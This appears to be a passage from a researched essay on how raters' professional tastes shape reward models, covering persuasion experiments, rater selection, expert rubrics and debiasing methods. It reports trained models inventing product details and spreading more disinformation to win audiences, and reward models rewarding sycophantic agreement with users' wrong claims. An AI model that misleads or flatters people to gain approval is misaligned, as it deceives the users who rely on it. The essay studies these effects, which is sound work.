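The targeting result is also relevant to paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on the rating pool as a whole. But raters who hold the conversation themselves may reveal something about who they are. And if a company sends legal questions to lawyers, the chatbot can tailor its answers to lawyers based on the question alone.

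### Training to win customers, voters and arguments

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot competes for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose between two messages. Each model then learned to write more like the majority's favorite. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

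The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but most forms of misbehavior became more common, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In one post, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama also won more often after training, but disinformation in its posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

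Many of the increases are large only in relative terms. In the simpler version of the training, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent from a base of 0.91 percent, or from roughly nine pitches in 1,024 to 15. The trained pitches won only 50.1 percent of the time, so the extra misrepresentation came with no meaningful gain in sales.

The paper's best-known figures also come from different experiments. Its abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. In the detailed results, the vote gain is from Llama, while the other two increases are from Qwen, which had a smaller gain in votes.

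El and Zou tested one result on real people. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. The sales skill the model had learned from a simulated audience, which included no marketers, therefore carried over to real people.

In the largest study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12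 possible replies at each turn.

With open models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the further shift in opinion was only about 0.6 points. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't make them reliably more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points.

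| Source and model | Target | Gain | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou, Qwen's posts | Audience's choice | Beats its untrained version 57.5% of the time | Disinformation up 3.1 points |
| El and Zou, Llama's posts | Audience's choice | Beats its untrained version 52.4% of the time | Disinformation down 2.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | Change in political opinion | 2.3 points more persuasive | Accurate claims down 2.2 points |

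The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect rather than what makes the chatbots persuasive. They changed more minds when they made more factual claims, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce more false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Raters may have had more influence on one result in that study. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training but couldn't see what it involved. Raters who liked confident, detailed answers could have contributed, as could user feedback, new example answers or a change in OpenAI's instructions.

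### Whether the persuasive trades left a mark

None of the studies of persuasion and engagement described above compared the ratings of marketers, lawyers, debaters or social-media writers with other people's.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the media scholar Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, which holds that rules and processes can persuade people just as words can. Raters choose some ways of writing over others, and the chatbot repeats those choices to millions of users. Because users can't see who made the choices or why, they may mistake one group's taste for the correct way to write.

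This describes how a copywriter's standard could come to look neutral, but it isn't evidence that one has, because the paper is theoretical and contains no ratings. Lodoen and Orchard describe raters by nationality, age, ethnicity and education. They also note that Anthropic's researchers picked raters who wrote well, hoping they would judge answers better. Like Meta's test of writing style, this choice could favor people who write for a living, but not persuaders in particular.

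Ordinary raters may also reward a persuasive style. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), three older chatbots replied to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every chatbot reply expressed trust in the writer, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Human replies that had changed a writer's mind seldom did this. Yet in 83 percent of cases, crowdworkers judged the chatbot's reply more likely than the human one to change the writer's mind.

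Each human reply in that comparison had already persuaded the person it was written for, while the chatbots' replies were never shown to that person. The crowdworkers may therefore have rewarded replies for sounding persuasive rather than for being able to change someone's mind. Dönmez and Falenska attribute the chatbots' style to training on human preferences, but they didn't compare the models with versions from before that training. Still, their result suggests that a pool of raters without marketers or lawyers could favor this style.

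In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy by text. Chatbots instructed to persuade by giving information moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

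The chatbots' lead came mostly from volume. They sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The chatbots also used fewer words of strong conviction, such as "absolutely", so emphatic language doesn't explain their success.

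These results make raters' craft a poor explanation for the chatbots' lead, since a copywriter would probably cut most of those claims. Debaters might reward them, because competitive debating trains people to present many facts quickly. Raters from different persuasive trades could therefore teach a reward model opposite preferences. But craft may still have helped the slowed-down chatbot match the coached debaters with so few words, though the experiment doesn't show where it learned to do that.

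A simpler possibility is that raters like detailed answers because they seem helpful. A chatbot that learns to give many details will also make many claims, and so may become more persuasive even if no one rewarded persuasion. In that case, even a large share of marketers in the rater pool would not explain the chatbot's persuasiveness.

The experiments with sales, votes and retention show that a chatbot can become persuasive or absorbing without raters from these trades. But none of the experiments varied who did the rating, so they don't rule out such raters' influence. The causes can also overlap, as at xAI, where raters' craft serves the company's stated wish for engagement. If xAI replaced its copywriters with a reward based on clicks, its chatbot might become even more engaging.

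## When professional judgment belongs in a model, and how to limit it when it does not

A copywriter at xAI who rewards a good hook is doing what the company hired her to do, so xAI has no reason to correct her, though a user who wanted a plain answer may disagree. Whether her taste is a fault in the reward model depends on why xAI asks raters for their judgment.

### Whose judgment a rating stands for

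Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three possible reasons for using raters' judgments. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under the evidence model, they help the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they decide on the public's behalf. Each model calls for different raters and a different response when they disagree.

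| Model | Whom to choose as raters | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | An error, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | A sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its views well | Information about how opinion divides |
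| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as "extension" because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. An early Anthropic project is closer to "evidence" because its crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and Anthropic did not filter them by how often they agreed.

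Suppose a user asks when a hospital will close its maternity ward, and two answers give the same date. One names the announcement the date came from. The other is a little clearer, but a journalist marks it down because it names no source.

Under the extension model, she is right only if the designers would have given the same rating. If they want short answers without sources, her rating is an error, even if her reasons are good, and they can overrule her.

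A journalist who gives higher ratings to answers that name a source helps the reward model favor accurate answers if those answers are more often correct. Her habit helps if, for example, 90 percent of them are correct, compared with 70 percent of the others. It doesn't help if both kinds are correct 80 percent of the time, perhaps because the chatbot invents many of its sources. Her ratings are also a poor guide to what most users want, since journalists probably care more about sources than other people do.

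Under the authority model, her vote counts as much as anyone else's, and the company can't discard it because she disagrees with the designers. But even when every vote is sincere, the pool can skew the scores by overrepresenting one profession. Suppose journalists choose the sourced answer 90 percent of the time and everyone else chooses it 55 percent of the time. Journalists are a tiny share of the population, so a representative panel would produce a score gap of about 0.20. A pool that is 30 percent journalists would produce a gap of 0.64.

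A company can't easily combine these models. If it selects raters for agreeing with its researchers, it can't also present their choices as the public's. Coyne warns that presenting them this way can make the company look less responsible for the chatbot than it is. Another problem is that instructions can be vague about whose standard to apply. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," which could mean by the company's standard, the public's or their own.

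Coyne recommends choosing a model for each kind of question. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from people who know the subject, and politically controversial questions call for authority. Tone mostly falls under extension, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. On this view, a copywriter's hook is a fault only if the company doesn't want it. That seems too generous to the company, since the user has to read past the hook to reach the answer.

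### Standards that fit the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, which for a chatbot means being a good assistant. In their view, raters already judge answers this way. A labeler who decides which answer follows the instructions better is judging how good it is as an assistant's answer, not how much she would enjoy it.

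The journalist's norm of naming sources belongs in the reward model wherever a good assistant would follow it. That includes questions about hospital closures and drug doses, but not a request for a birthday poem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a reward model learned from judgments in one context is unlikely to work well in another. A reward model that applies the norm too widely can therefore start to favor poems with references.

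When a choice is hard, the good assistant they describe also helps the person make an informed decision instead of pretending to know which option is best. This favors a lawyer's habit of setting out the options over a salesperson's habit of steering the customer toward one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to behave, relies mostly on the chatbot's judgment instead of fixed rules, as people rely on the judgment of "experienced senior professionals." The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that people trust professionals partly because they are accountable. Doctors and lawyers need a license, and they can be sued or lose that license. A chatbot that has learned a lawyer's manner faces none of this, so its manner may lead users to trust it more than they should.

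Professions also have their own interests. A lawyer who rewards every answer that ends with "consult a lawyer" may be protecting the user, but the advice also brings lawyers work. It is reasonable in a contested custody case but makes much less sense for a form that a court designed for people without lawyers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial reply by proposing that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate its standards. Tenants and court staff could then challenge a rule that mainly benefits lawyers, and an occupation could defend its interests openly. In one of the researchers' examples, most users would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but they suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. A screenwriter who marks down every competent AI script to protect her income makes a similar claim but hides it in a quality rating. The researchers propose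 a research program but don't test a procedure for such negotiations.

### Professionals who write the standards down

Some developers now ask for professional standards directly. Three large tests from 2025 show what happens when they do.

| Test | Experts | Their task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Write criteria for health answers and grade answers against shared criteria | Same verdict in 77.5% of cases |
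| GDPval | Professionals from 44 occupations | Write tasks from their own work and compare the results | 71% |
| PRBench | 182 legal and financial professionals | Write and weight criteria for answers in their field | 93.9% on whether a criterion is valid; 0.59 on whether an answer meets it (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians in OpenAI's HealthBench on whether an answer met one of 34 shared criteria. The physicians gave positive verdicts 77 percent of the time, and two people doing so at random would agree about 65 percent of the time. A rough calculation puts the physicians' agreement at only about 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

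Differences in physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Differences between the criteria explained another 15.8 percent, and neither explained the remaining 81.8 percent. That remainder could include both physicians' reactions to particular answers and chance, which can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice. Medicine could still have strong norms, because a norm that all physicians share produces no disagreement among them, and HealthBench had no lay graders to reveal it.

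Physicians disagreed on 28 percent of cases when the conversation left out something they needed to know. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. A developer can therefore reduce some disagreement by including more of the information physicians need in the test cases.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of trades. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, some of them at BBC News, Condé Nast and large law firms, wrote its 1,320 tasks. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabeled work by people and AI models, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The graders considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, so their verdicts combine expertise with their trade's taste. A grading model trained to imitate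 them agreed with them 66 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another.

Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports that lawyers and finance experts wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional certificate or at least six years' experience. Other experts accepted nearly all the criteria as valid. They agreed less on whether a given answer met them, although the two figures in the table aren't directly comparable because only the second corrects for chance agreement. The legal criteria include separate categories for handling uncertainty and disclosing risks, so anyone can look up how much caution these lawyers asked for.

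Experts' criteria seem worth having. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports a test in which AI judges were about 27 percent more accurate with criteria written by experts than with criteria written by a language model. But a profession doesn't always have one standard to write down.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. "What a psychiatrist would want" can therefore have several answers, though a sample of three can't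 show how common each approach is in psychiatry.

Averaging can hide such a conflict. Suppose a reply that immediately refers the user to a crisis line gets scores of 5, 1 and 3 from the psychiatrists, and a vague reply gets 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages would learn to score them the same, even though one psychiatrist thinks the first is excellent and none of them likes the second much.

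Clinicians can also write criteria that other people apply. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters reached substantial agreement, and the researchers planned to use experts as raters in future work. A company could therefore put a medical norm into a reward model without using doctors as raters.

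### How a rubric exposes a norm and fixes it in place

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for questions about eviction. An answer earns 8 points for the correct deadline, 6 for naming the right form and 4 for advising the user to see a lawyer. An answer that gets the deadline and form right but leaves out the advice scores 14 out of 18, or 78 percent. Anyone who reads the rubric can see that the lawyer wants that advice and how many points it earns, and a tenants' group can ask why it is included.

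The rubric also applies the preference every time. A lawyer comparing two answers might overlook the missing advice when the user has already mentioned having a lawyer. A grader who follows the rubric takes off the 4 points anyway, and training rewards the chatbot for giving the advice to everyone. If the lawyer made a mistake or the law changes, the rubric will keep rewarding the wrong answer until someone edits it. Criteria can have effects their author didn't intend, as when rubrics written to reward social harmony made a model more sycophantic.

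*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical test, criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining why one point matters more than another. *GAPS* generates its criteria from medical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace. But professional bodies write many of these guidelines, so the criteria may still reflect professional norms, set by a committee instead of an individual doctor.

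Scores also depend on how criteria are worded. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which vague criteria led raters to interpret rubrics differently or rely on a general impression. Even when criteria are precise, scores depend on who applies them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, has 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, and its researchers chose their main grading model partly because it was stricter about counting a criterion as met.

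A rubric can also favor longer answers, since they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

Good rubrics are expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test, three experts worked in turn on each question's model answer and criteria. Each earned between $44 and $74 per question, for a total of roughly $130 to $220. A developer that can't afford this for thousands of questions may reuse a few general criteria, which makes a norm suited to one case more likely to affect others.

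### Recording who the raters are

A company has to identify a professional norm before it can limit it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) asks whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Recording each rater's occupation would help answer this. The company could then, for example, compare lawyers' choices with other raters' and calculate how much the lawyers' choices affect the reward model.

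HealthBench's published data did not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess them from the cases each physician had graded. They found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when grading within their own specialty, but their guesses were too rough to rule out an effect.

Recording raters' occupations doesn't remove their professional preferences from the reward model, and it threatens their privacy. In a pool of 40 people, "former sports editor" may identify one person and expose every choice they made. Before publishing GDPval tasks, OpenAI removed details that could identify the experts. A developer could instead publish broad categories such as "media", but this would group copywriters with reporters, who may want opposite things from a first sentence. The records should also cover reviewers, since their tastes can spread to the raters.

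### Mixing the panel

Hiring raters from many trades reduces the influence of any one trade. This works best against a norm that people outside the trade dislike or don't share, such as a copywriter's taste for hooks. It can't remove a preference that most raters have in common. Ordinary readers, for example, ranked news articles much as journalists did.

Mixing doctors with lay raters can also remove expertise. Suppose a doctor notices a dangerous dose 90 percent of the time and a lay rater notices it 40 percent of the time. If one doctor and two lay raters vote independently, the majority will catch the error only about 59 percent of the time. The company would do better to let the doctor decide alone. For a question of tone, it might reasonably give the doctor only one vote.

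A representative panel isn't always the fairest one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, to judge whether an answer is harmful, it may be better to choose the people the harm would affect most. They may know more about the harm, and the majority may not notice it at all.

### Asking separate questions

A company can keep the doctor's knowledge without her taste by asking about accuracy, style and appeal separately. The reward model, or several reward models, would then give an answer three scores, and the company would combine them:

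total = a · accuracy + s · style + p · appeal

The company chooses the weights a, s and p. If copywriters' liking for hooks affects only the appeal score, setting p to zero removes that preference's effect without discarding the copywriters' judgments of accuracy. Coyne recommends separating the scores this way so that each question can go to suitable raters, and cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than a single overall rating.

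The method assumes that people can answer each question separately. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had eight factors to rate but relied on an overall sense of risk. Similarly, a copywriter might rate an answer as more accurate because she enjoyed its lively opening. Setting p to zero would then leave part of her taste in the accuracy score. Asking different people about accuracy and appeal would prevent this, but it requires more raters. Somebody would still have to decide how to weight the scores, and Coyne points out that this choice again raises the question of whose judgment should count.

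The journalist's norm is harder to separate than the copywriter's because a missing source may be a fault of accuracy or of style. If the company doesn't tell raters which category to use, some will penalize it under both and others under neither.

### Modeling groups of raters separately

A developer can train a model to predict how each rater or group would judge a response, then decide how much each one counts, instead of mixing everyone's votes. Jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that Coyne discusses, does this for individual raters. The developer picks the members of an imaginary jury and uses their predicted verdict. The developer could give lawyers most of the seats for legal questions and few for jokes.

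This is the most flexible remedy, but it needs a lot of data. If 10,000 comparisons come equally from ten occupations, each group has only 1,000, and the margin of error around a win rate near 50 percent grows from about 1 point to 3. The number of labelers matters even more, as it did with the three journalists who rated news articles. If individual lawyers typically differ from their profession's average by 20 points, an estimate from four of them will typically be off by about 10.

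Occupation may also be the wrong way to group labelers. A model of psychiatrists would average the three approaches that Jafari and colleagues found. Grouping labelers by how they rate would keep those approaches separate, and the company wouldn't need to know anyone's occupation. But without that information, it couldn't tell which norms came from a profession.

Some methods protect small groups without letting the developer choose whose judgments count. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues proposed training that gives priority to whichever group the model currently serves worst. If lawyers are that group, the method strengthens their norm, which is desirable if they have noticed a danger others missed, but not if they only want more hedging. Strategyproof training guards against dishonest ratings, but it greatly lowers average satisfaction and does not limit the influence of sincere professional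 tastes.

### Correcting the reward model afterward

A developer may discover a bias only after the ratings are in. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a way to remove it without training the reward model again. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it gives a score. The researchers fed it pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, and calculated the average difference between the lists. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every answer:

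corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length 1, and p · h measures how strongly the answer shows the feature. For example, a list might have only two numbers, one for the liveliness of the opening and one for correctness. Two equally correct answers have the values (3, 4) and (1, 4). If the score is half the liveliness plus the correctness, they score 5.5 and 4.5. Removing the liveliness leaves (0, 4) for both, so both score 4.

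The researchers tried this on five reward models, most of them among the best available. It reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, and in some models to the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models was 70.1 percent before the corrections and between 69.3 and 70.1 percent afterward. The researchers concluded that the corrections did no significant harm, but their criterion allowed for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the five best models on the test's leaderboard. On school mathematics problems, the highest-scoring of 64 answers was correct 62.1 percent of the time before the length correction and 62.8 percent afterward.

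In one experiment, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." They also chose correct answers less often when those answers expressed doubt. If lawyers who reward hedging affected these models at all, other influences outweighed theirs. But the experiment used only one simple form of hedging, and a lawyer might reward a precise exception while disliking a vague disclaimer.

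The correction failed for sycophancy. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. In these models, undeserved agreement seems to share a direction with useful signals. Like the agreement penalty, the correction can only target something the developer has already identified and can show in examples.

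Nobody appears to have tried the method on an occupational norm. A taste for lively openings might be a good first test, because a researcher can rewrite the first sentence of an answer and leave the rest alone. A journalist's demand for sources would probably be harder to remove cleanly. If answers with sources are usually more accurate, the direction for sources will overlap with the direction for accuracy, and removing one will remove some of the other. The researchers tested the corrected models only by having them score and select answers, so it is unclear how a chatbot trained with one would behave.
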